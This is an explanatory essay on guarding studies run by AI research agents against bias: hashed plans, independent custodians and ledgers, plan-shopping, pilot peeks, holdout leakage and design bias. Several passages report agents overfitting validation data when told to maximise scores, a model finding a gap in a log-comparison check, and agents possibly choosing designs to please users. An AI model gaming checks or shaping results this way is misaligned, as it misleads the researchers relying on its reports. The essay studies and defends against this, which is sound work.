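In one exception to the procedure, the expert could not retrieve the raw Raman map for the four-layer device in time, so the second hash covered his written description of it instead. That hash shows that the description did not change, but not that it was accurate.

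The agent matched the expert on both devices, in both the stacking and the level of confidence. This evidence is clean but limited. The agent had two possible answers for one device and three for the other, so random guessing would have matched both stackings one time in six. Both devices also had the more stable kind of stacking, so an agent that always chose that kind would have been right twice. Still, the answer was not obvious, since another model got the four-layer device wrong in a later session without most of the reference library.

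Gomez and colleagues committed in advance to publishing the results for every eligible device in the order they measured them. The hashes could not have prevented the team from leaving out a session, because a sealed verdict still matches its hash even if the session is never reported.

### A sealed log can still be false

All these procedures depend on records, which the harness usually writes itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None does; thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only a log that the framework writes about itself. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, though it gave one partial credit. People checked some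 of the audit's other findings but not this one.

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody later edits the fifth entry, its hash and every hash after it no longer match. But the chain can't reveal an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, because all the hashes still match.

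Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can pass its check even when the records in it are false. They added a chain to a coding harness, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Records can also be misleading by accident. When a model sent several tool commands at once to SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had kept a separate account.

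Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Majority votes among human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. COMPare's researchers could find undeclared outcomes because they had the plan as well as the paper, but a reader with only the harness's log has no plan to compare it with.

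### A second writer

The remedy is a second record that the harness cannot write to. Dai and colleagues ran one logging process between the harness and the model, and another that recorded which programs ran and which files changed. Both wrote to a separate ledger with its own permissions, and a public service time-stamped it. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record and reported anything that appeared in only one.

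Dai and colleagues settled the comparison rules before a new set of runs and tried them on records from three harnesses. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or changed entries in 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, a model that knew the rules found a gap in the comparison. The team closed it with a one-line change, and the model then failed in 50 further attempts, although the stricter version raised a few false alarms.

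A ledger's reliability still depends on whoever runs it. As a further check, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 exchanges in those 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Researchers can't count on every provider to keep such copies, which is another reason to have an independent office run the custodian.

In the tutoring trial, the custodian can be the second writer. It keeps its own list of every process that opens the scores, in a place where neither the agent nor the harness can write, and it sends the hash of the list to the time-stamping service. An outsider could then check a sequence like this one:

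| Time | Who recorded it | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Time-stamping service | The plan's hash arrived |
| 10:03 | Custodian | The sealed runner opened the scores |
| 10:04 | Custodian | The result and the plan went out together |
| 10:05 | Custodian | The agent opened the scores |

If the custodian's list also showed the agent opening the scores at 9:40, the plan would still match its hash, but the analysis would not have been blind.

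## Several plans, pilot peeks and plan-shopping

A time-stamped hash and a custodian's list can prove that one plan came before one result, but they can't show how many other plans there were. Suppose ten copies of an agent each lock a plan to test whether the tutoring programme affects a different outcome, such as reading, arithmetic or attendance. The programme affects none of them. Each copy follows its plan exactly and tests at the 5% level. If the ten tests are independent, at least one will be significant about 40% of the time.

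In plan-shopping, a researcher makes several plans and reports only the one whose result is welcome. The researcher publishes that result with its plan, the plan's hash and the access records, all of them genuine. COMPare's method of checking the paper against its plan would find nothing wrong, because the selection happened between plans.

### Registering too late or too often

Researchers could shop for plans before they had agents, and may have done so. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) lists several ways to misuse a registry. A researcher can finish an experiment and then register a plan that fits the result, which Yamada calls PARKing (preregistering after the results are known). A researcher can also register many nearly identical experiments and report only the successful ones, or register once and repeat the experiment until the data support the hypothesis.

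Reviewers are unlikely to notice, because they don't know what else the researcher has registered and can't rely on the dates of data files. Yamada argues that these tricks are more tempting than inventing data because they are small extensions of ordinary practice and carry less risk. The article gives no evidence of how common they are.

A custodian can expose PARKing on the data it holds, because its list shows who opened the data and when. It can't prevent someone from registering too many plans, since each plan does come before its result. Yamada expected this to favor rich laboratories, because someone has to pay for the discarded experiments. The expense is much less of an obstacle when a run costs about $3, as in Gao and Xiao's study of trading records.

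Many registered studies are not made public. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* followed up a sample of 169 studies registered on the Open Science Framework by November 2017. At least four years later, 104 were public. Researchers most often gave practical reasons for not sharing the rest, such as lack of time or a change of job, and less often cited null results or rejection by a journal. So most of the missing studies probably don't result from plan-shopping. But a reader who finds an old registration without a paper can't tell whether the study failed or never started.

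### A pilot that decides whether to go on

Plan-shopping can also happen within a single study. Suppose researchers look at the first tenth of their data and continue only if the result looks promising, say if its test statistic $z_1$ is above 1. They then collect the other nine tenths and test everything together with a one-sided test at 2.5%, which requires $z > 1.96$. If $z_2$ is the statistic for the later data alone, the combined statistic is

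$$z = \sqrt{0.1}\,z_1 + \sqrt{0.9}\,z_2$$

With no real effect, $z_1$ exceeds 1 in 15.9% of studies. Among those, the chance of a false positive is

$$P(z > 1.96 \mid z_1 > 1) = \frac{1}{0.159}\int_1^\infty \varphi(x)\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.96 - \sqrt{0.1}\,x}{\sqrt{0.9}}\right)\right]dx \approx 0.062$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative version. The studies that continue all start with a lucky tenth, which makes the final test wrong about 6% of the time instead of 2.5%. If the researchers leave the pilot out of the final test, its luck no longer counts and the rate returns to 2.5%.

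The last column below assumes a real effect that the full study would detect 80% of the time.

| | False positives among studies that continue | False positives among all studies started | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peek | 2.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| Peek, pilot kept in the final test | 6.2% | 1.0% | 40% |
| Peek, pilot left out | 2.5% | 0.4% | 34% |

The peek is a poor strategy even for an unscrupulous researcher. It leads them to abandon more than half of the real effects, because a tenth of the data is too small a sample to show them reliably, and it produces fewer false positives per study started. *Pilot-Dropping Backfires* (2018), a post on the blog Data Colada, makes a similar claim in discussing Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception. In each of Bem's nine studies the effect was larger among the people who took part earlier, as one would expect if he had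 kept only the promising pilots. The post concludes that dropping pilots is not a plausible explanation for this pattern, and not a particularly worrying form of p-hacking.

That is reassuring about researchers who can run only a few studies. It is less reassuring about agents, because abandoned pilots use little data. A study with this kind of peek uses on average 24% as much data as a full one, so the same amount of data yields about 1.6 times as many false positives as full studies would. Readers also see only the studies that continued, and the error rate for those is 6%. If researchers reported every abandoned pilot, readers could take them into account.

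Someone has to check the early data for faults, such as a blank column from one school or scores that run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. In the tutoring trial, the custodian could show the checkers the first 40 scores without saying which pupils had tutoring. A decision to stop because half the scores are missing would then not depend on whether tutoring seems to work. Checkers who can see the difference between the groups may look harder for faults when it disappoints them, so hiding the difference is safer than relying on a promise to ignore it.

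The human gate in Just Furnish Context could serve either purpose, because the person who sees the 10% sample can stop the analysis, and the full analysis includes that sample. There is no sign that anyone has misused the gate, but stopping because the sample looked dull would recreate the pilot problem.

### How repeated scores give away a holdout

An agent that can request scores can also learn about hidden data without opening the file. Suppose it predicts which of 100 pupils will pass an exam and learns that 61% of its predictions are right. It changes its prediction for one pupil and the score rises to 62%. It now knows that pupil's result, and it can do the same for the other 99.

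Honest analysts leak information to themselves more slowly. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so nothing could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. The analyst looked for columns that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier was right over 63% of the time on both sets, but only half the time on fresh data. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the columns, it was no longer a valid test of the classifier.

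Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst asks how well a classifier does, the program compares the classifier's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout. If the two are close, within about 4 percentage points in the experiment, the program returns only the training figure, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the cut-off, so the analyst can't work out the exact holdout figure by approaching it in small steps.

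With this program, the analyst no longer overfitted to the random data. In a second experiment, where 20 of the columns carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The mathematical guarantee allows a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but it needs a great deal of data. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions, wants every answer to be within 4 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and has a budget of ten questions that reveal overfitting. The formula in the proof requires about 86 million records, while giving each question its own fresh sample would take about 260,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work on a dataset of that size but doesn't guarantee that it will.

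*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler program that answers only yes or no, for confirming hypotheses before publication. A yes-or-no answer reveals less about the held-out data than a score does, but a long enough series of answers still reveals some information about it.

### How much agents overfit in practice

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model revise a classification program for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They tried different rules for accepting changes, always using the same 2,000 records. They then tested each accepted change on 50,000 separate records and called it false if it brought no improvement there.

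| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False, in 30 runs | Final improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Significance test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Same test at 5% divided by 1,600 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| The team's own method, REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Nearly one in five changes under the first rule was false. Dividing the 5% evenly among all 1,600 possible proposals stopped this but also blocked most of the real progress. With 10,000 records, the same rule reached 6.90 points, so the loss depends heavily on the amount of data.

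The model receives only REUSE's decision to accept or reject each change, so the records can affect its next proposals only through the series of decisions so far. The method counts every series that could have occurred. It also gives early proposals larger shares of its error allowance. Each of eight proposals in the first round gets 1/32 of the allowance, compared with 1/1,600 under the even split, and later proposals get far less.

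*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found much less cause for concern. Agents running on Claude Opus worked on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred attempts. The harness kept the validation records out of the agents' workspace and returned only a score, and the agents' scores stayed close to their results on separate data. The agents did just as well when the harness returned only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best. They overfitted badly only when the researchers gave them the validation records and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of the 102 models saved in that setting, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation records than on separate data.

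The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Even under the rule that accepted 75 false changes, the reused records overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 percentage points. Leakage of that size matters little when the goal is a good classifier, but in a confirmatory test of whether a treatment has any effect, half a point may be the entire finding.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

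Some researchers study AI agents by giving them the games and puzzles that psychologists give to people. A harness has no data to withhold before such a study, because running the study produces the data. If the result is disappointing, the researcher can reword the prompt and run the study again.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much room this leaves. The example is anchoring, people's tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number and a lower one after seeing a low number. Vaccaro tested it with every combination of these choices:

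| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt: human-like persona, incentive or none | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor from a plausible answer | 3 |
| How the prompt presents the anchor | 3 |
| Question | 5 |
| Outliers kept or removed | 2 |

Vaccaro scored each of the 2,430 versions on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine models, so a researcher could pick three that show a human-like effect and present them as evidence that the finding is robust.

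Some of the spread may reflect real differences, since models may vary in how easily an anchor sways them and a distant anchor may have a different effect from a near one. Only the treatment of outliers is purely a choice of analysis, and the other five choices define 1,215 different experiments. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and makes no claim about whether language models are prone to anchoring. The simulation still shows that a claim about "language models" in general can depend on which few models a paper reports.

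Vaccaro's proposed template asks researchers to register the exact prompts, model versions and settings, and their rules for retries and refused answers. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they have to list all of them beforehand and report all of them afterwards. They can adjust the experiment after a pilot if they register the rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions when accuracy exceeds 90%.

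Researchers filling in the template also report how many versions of the prompt they tried during piloting, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts may be good practice, but readers should know if the registered version is the one that happened to give the expected answer.

Horton and others, cited by Vaccaro, doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price is the reason to require it, since cost no longer discourages people from searching. This is partly convincing, but registering a plan takes little effort too. The template relies on researchers to report their pilots honestly, and Vaccaro accepts that some will lie. A harness could fill in the pilot history from its own log, which would catch pilots the researcher forgot to report but miss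 any run elsewhere.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

The obvious remedy for plan-shopping is a single registry that covers every run of every copy of an agent. It should count plans by dataset rather than by user, because a user can open a second account. The data's custodian is well placed to keep the registry, since nobody can test a plan without the data the custodian holds. Researchers may worry that rivals will steal their ideas, so the registry can publish a hash of each plan at once and the plan itself later. Outsiders can then count the plans before they can read them. The scheme fails for public data, such as the CMS collision records, because anyone can download a copy and test plans in private.

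A custodian could also limit the number of plans. With at most three independent tests at 5%, the chance of a false positive can't exceed about 14%. But a limit reserves the data for whoever submits plans first, and one careless user with a dozen agents could use up all the plans allowed for a national cohort study in an afternoon. Somebody would also have to decide whether two plans that differ in a single cut-off count as one.

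Dividing the significance threshold by the number of plans allows more questions but makes each one harder to answer. Ten plans each tested at 0.5% instead of 5% have a combined false-positive rate of just under 5%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% threshold has only a 50% chance at 0.5%, and needs about 70% more data to get back to 80%.

The researchers also need to know the number of plans in advance, which is difficult if people keep returning to the same data for years. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) show in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that false positives accumulate when many researchers test one open dataset in turn, and they discuss the difficulties of correcting for it. One option is to give plan number $t$ a share of $1/[t(t+1)]$ of the 5%, the same weights Sun and colleagues use for their rounds.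 The shares never add up to more than the full 5%, however many plans follow. But the first plan gets half of the allowance and the tenth gets 1/110, so the test of a good question can fail only because somebody asked it late.

Dividing the threshold also assumes that nobody wrote a later plan with an earlier result in mind. The lock marks everything an agent does after the release as exploratory, but a researcher can start a fresh copy of the agent and include the first one's findings in its instructions. The registry should record which results had already been released when each plan was submitted, and treat a later plan from the same team as exploratory unless it uses new data.

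Automatically publishing every committed plan sacrifices the least statistical power, because it leaves the thresholds unchanged and lets readers see what else the researchers tried. The Open Science Framework already makes registrations public after a four-year embargo, and *An Inception-Cohort Study* found that this substantially increases the number of studies that become known. Four years is far too long for agents that finish a study in an hour. The registry also has to publish the results, because readers can't tell from a plan alone whether it failed. The lock's custodian already releases each result automatically and could send a copy to the registry at the same time.

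The drawback is that readers would face long lists of plans, many abandoned for mundane reasons, and few people compare even one plan with one paper. The harness should count the plans and print the tally beside the verdict, for example "plan 7 of 10 on these scores; 1 supported, 9 not supported".

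## Designs chosen in advance to give the wanted answer

The harness's tally of plans shows when a researcher has needed several attempts to get the result she wanted. It won't reveal bias in the choice of design if she can already predict roughly what each design will show, because she then needs only one attempt. She can pick the design most likely to give the answer she wants, lock a plan for it and follow the plan exactly.

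Suppose a tutoring programme helps pupils who are behind, does little for average pupils and does nothing for those who are ahead. The three groups are equally large. A trial compares 100 tutored pupils with 100 untutored ones, and we measure effects in standard deviations of the test score. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} = 0.141$, and a study of the pupils who are behind finds a significant benefit with probability

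$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{0.141} - 1.96\right) \approx 0.94$$

| Pupils in the study | True effect | Chance of a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0 | 2.5% |
| Average | 0.1 | 10% |
| Behind | 0.5 | 94% |
| Equal shares of all three | 0.2 | 29% |

The researcher studying only pupils who are behind doesn't need to peek at the scores or discard a plan, and the harness would correctly print "plan 1 of 1". Her test is valid for those pupils. But if she concludes that tutoring raises test scores in general, a school that tutors everyone will get an average gain of 0.2, less than half of what she found. Repeating the study wouldn't reveal the problem, because another team using the same design would also succeed 94% of the time.

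### Other choices that work the same way

| Choice | A version that favours the programme |
|---|---|
| Comparison condition | Compare tutoring with no extra help instead of the same hours of supervised homework |
| Population | Enrol the pupils most likely to benefit |
| Outcome measure | Test the exercises that tutors practised with their pupils |
| Duration | Test pupils the day after the last session, before they forget anything |
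| Sample size | Enrol too few pupils to detect an unwanted effect |

The last choice, a small sample, can hide harm. It is easy to overlook because a small sample usually makes it harder to claim success. If a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 patients in each group will miss the increase about 73% of the time. It would need about 430 in each group to detect the increase 80% of the time. A locked plan can make the small trial look more trustworthy, because the researchers named the side effect in advance and then reported no significant difference.

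Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, examined industry trials in rheumatology and described "design bias", in which a sponsor uses early data to design trials that are likely to succeed. This conflicts with equipoise, the principle that patients should enter a trial only if it is uncertain which treatment is better. Schimetta, Poelz and colleagues (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias and randomized controlled trials*, replied that company trials don't follow this principle, because companies can't risk their hypotheses being wrong, but that such trials are still necessary for medical progress.

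Trials with commercial sponsors succeed more often. *Randomised trials in context* cites a study of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of those with an industry sponsor had favourable outcomes, compared with 50% of those with a government sponsor. In another study, of 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, the new treatment did better in 74% of trials with a for-profit sponsor and 53% of those with a non-profit sponsor.

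These gaps are compatible with design bias but don't establish it. Companies may test drugs that are further along in development and more likely to work. They may also switch outcomes or leave failures unpublished. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* notes that few studies of sponsorship had adjusted for differences in design or treatment.

### When a reader can trust an informed researcher

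Economists have modelled what a reader should believe when a researcher knows more than the reader and wants a particular answer. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, assume that the researcher always wants to reject the null hypothesis. She can hide results but can't falsify them, and the reader doesn't know which results she has. The researcher and reader otherwise start with the same beliefs. The reader announces a decision rule, then the researcher submits a plan before she sees the data and chooses what to report.

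In their example, a researcher may have run an experiment at two sites. The reader thinks there is a 90% chance that she has data from the first and a 50% chance that she has data from the second. The table shows what happens under four rules, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column gives the results if the real effect is twice the standard error at one site.

| Reader's rule | False positives | Real effects detected |
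|---|---|---|
| Believe whatever she reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use only the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Use every site she lists in advance, and don't reject if one is missing | 4.8% | 72% |

Only the first rule exceeds the 5% limit. The excess is small because there are only two sites, but with ten possible results, the false-positive rate rises to nearly 50%. The last rule detects almost as many real effects as the first while staying within the limit.

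Kasy and Spiess prove a general version of this result. The reader should let the researcher choose any test that has the right false-positive rate when all the data are available, and should assume the worst about any result she doesn't report. She then gains nothing by hiding a result, and the reader still benefits from her knowledge of which test is likely to work. Dunnington hid his angle to guard against unconscious bias, which the model leaves out because a rational researcher working alone has no reason to cheat herself.

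Both sites in the example measure the same effect, so choosing one in advance can't mislead anyone. Kasy and Spiess also consider a case with different treatments, where the null hypothesis is that none of them works. The best simple plan can then be to test only the most promising treatment. By the same reasoning, studying only pupils who are behind is a good way to find out whether tutoring helps anyone.

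This plan is not a valid test of whether tutoring helps on average. If tutoring harmed the other two groups enough to make the average effect negative, the study would still succeed 94% of the time. A reader who applied Kasy and Spiess's rule to the average would have to reject the plan, even if the researcher followed it exactly. The rule protects readers only if they specify which hypothesis they want tested.

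### When selection helps the reader

Selection can even make a report more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random observation with the highest of several seen by a self-interested researcher. The reader knows how many the researcher saw, so he can subtract the average excess from the reported figure. Whether selection helps or hurts the reader depends on how much the corrected figure still varies, which depends on the distribution of the random errors.

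| Shape of the errors | Spread of one random observation | Average excess of the higher of two | Spread of the higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

With normal errors, very high values are rare, so the highest observations fall close together and the reader learns more from a selected observation than from an unselected one. An exponential distribution has a thicker upper tail, which spreads the highest observations out, so the reader learns less. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two, and selection only shifts the figure, which makes no difference to a reader who allows for the shift.

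In one of their applications, which resembles a design choice, a researcher knows how each patient would do without the new treatment and puts the healthiest in the treatment group. If the errors are normally distributed, a reader who expects this selection learns more than from a properly randomised trial. But the basic version assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. In the tutoring example the effects differ, so to get from 0.5 to the average of 0.2 the reader would also need to know how much the effects vary between groups.

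The reader also has to know that selection took place. Di Tillio and colleagues find that an unsuspecting reader may be no worse off if the researcher chose between only two observations, because in a balanced case fewer missed effects offset the extra false positives. But as the number of observations to choose from grows, the reader ends up accepting the treatment whether or not it works. Their results therefore support disclosing selection more than they support tolerating it.

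### Expertise and the wanted verdict

Researchers can have good reason to choose a design by its expected result, because experts are supposed to use what they know. Nobody should test a drug at a dose too low to work, or tutor pupils who already get full marks. Ashcroft (2004), in *Ethics of randomised controlled trials*, compares design bias to the Bayesian practice of using prior knowledge to design a trial, but adds that the outcomes that interest sponsors often differ from those that interest patients and doctors. A sponsor can therefore use real expertise to design a trial that answers a question few patients would ask.

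A researcher may use her expertise to choose a design because its result will distinguish between rival claims, or because she expects it to give a particular answer. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models a researcher of the first kind, who registers the analysis with the lowest average risk, which is roughly the error she expects given her prior beliefs. If she later learns from the data that another analysis would have been better, she reports both.

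In the tutoring example, suppose one side claims that tutoring raises scores by 0.5 in every group, and the other claims that it raises them by 0.5 for pupils who are behind, 0.1 for those in the middle and 0 for those who are ahead. A study of pupils who are behind has a 94% chance of success under either claim, so its result can't help us choose between them. A study of pupils who are ahead has a 94% chance of success if the first claim is right and a 2.5% chance if the second is. An expert who wanted to settle the dispute would therefore study the pupils who are ahead, while one who wanted a success would avoid them.

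Reviewers can therefore ask, before the study starts, how likely it is to succeed under each rival claim. If the chances are nearly the same, the researcher needs another reason for the design. A high success rate across a researcher's past studies is weaker evidence of bad intent, because careful screening of ideas also produces successes. It would be stronger evidence if her claims regularly failed when other people chose the population or the comparison.

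Research agents allow a more direct test. Someone could give the same question to many fresh copies of an agent, tell half of them that the user hopes tutoring works and the other half that the user hopes it doesn't, and compare the designs they choose. If the user's hope changes which population or outcome measure the copies choose, they are choosing designs partly to get the answer the user wants. No difference would be less conclusive, since both halves may share a preference for positive results.

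### Remedies

Someone other than the researcher can choose the design. This keeps the researcher's interests out of the choice, but the other person may know less about the subject or have interests of their own. A rival of the tutoring company would choose the pupils who are ahead and report that tutoring is useless. As a compromise, the researcher can list the designs she considers fair, and a critic can choose one. She then has a reason to leave out any design that could embarrass her, so the critic should be able to add designs to the list.

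Choosing at random among acceptable designs prevents either side from picking the one that gives the answer it wants. With the three groups of pupils, the expected estimate is 0.2, which is the right average. But each draw selects only one group to study, so the result could be close to 0 or 0.5. Whoever lists the acceptable designs can also influence the result. If the researcher divides the pupils who are behind into three smaller groups and lists each separately, the expected estimate rises to 0.32.

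When feasible, including all the groups is better than drawing one, because the study can estimate the average effect and show how the effect varies. But the study has to be much larger. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 390 pupils in each arm, while 100 in each arm are more than enough to detect an effect of 0.5.

Stating the target population takes almost no effort. The plan would name the pupils the conclusion applies to, what the programme is compared with and when the test takes place, and the harness would print all this in the verdict: "supported for pupils who are behind, compared with no extra help, one day after the last session". The researcher can still write a broader headline, but readers can see where it goes beyond the test. This should be a minimum requirement for any locked plan.

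Researchers can also disclose which designs they rejected, why, and what result they expected from each. If a researcher writes "We left out pupils who are ahead because we expected no effect", readers know how far to generalise. This depends on her honesty, because nobody can check which designs she privately rejected. If she discloses nothing, a reader can use Kasy and Spiess's approach and assume no benefit in the groups she didn't study, which reduces her estimate of 0.5 to an average of 0.17.

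### When an agent can simulate thousands of designs

A human researcher usually compares a handful of designs. Before submitting a plan, an agent could simulate all 4,800 combinations of five comparison conditions, six populations, eight outcome measures, five durations and four sample sizes. The lock would not detect this, because simulations don't open the outcome file.

How well the search works depends on the agent's predictions, which may come from pilot data or from results it read in training, but they don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the true effects of 1,000 designs average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent's prediction errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the design with the highest prediction will have a predicted effect of about 0.66 and a true effect of about 0.43. The prediction is much too high, but with 100 subjects in each arm,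 choosing that design still raises the chance of a significant benefit to about 83%, from about 33% for a random design.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gave research agents 20 benchmark datasets to choose from when testing a method. One agent, Agent Laboratory, strongly favoured datasets in certain positions on the list. That is a poor way to choose a dataset, but it is different from choosing one to get a wanted result. Newer agents may behave differently, especially if their instructions reward positive findings.

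The same computing power makes the remedies easier to apply. If the agent has to run its simulations inside the harness, the log will record how many designs the agent compared and what it predicted for each. A log of 4,800 entries is too long to read, so the harness should summarise it, for example by stating that the chosen design had the highest predicted effect of all those simulated. The harness can't record a search that someone ran on another computer, or a choice the model made from memory without running a simulation.

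The harness can avoid that problem by simulating the submitted design itself under each rival claim and printing the chances of success beside the plan. For the study of pupils who are behind, it would print 94% for both claims, so a reviewer could send the plan back before anyone spent money on tutors. Someone would still have to supply the rival claims, preferably someone who expects the programme to fail.
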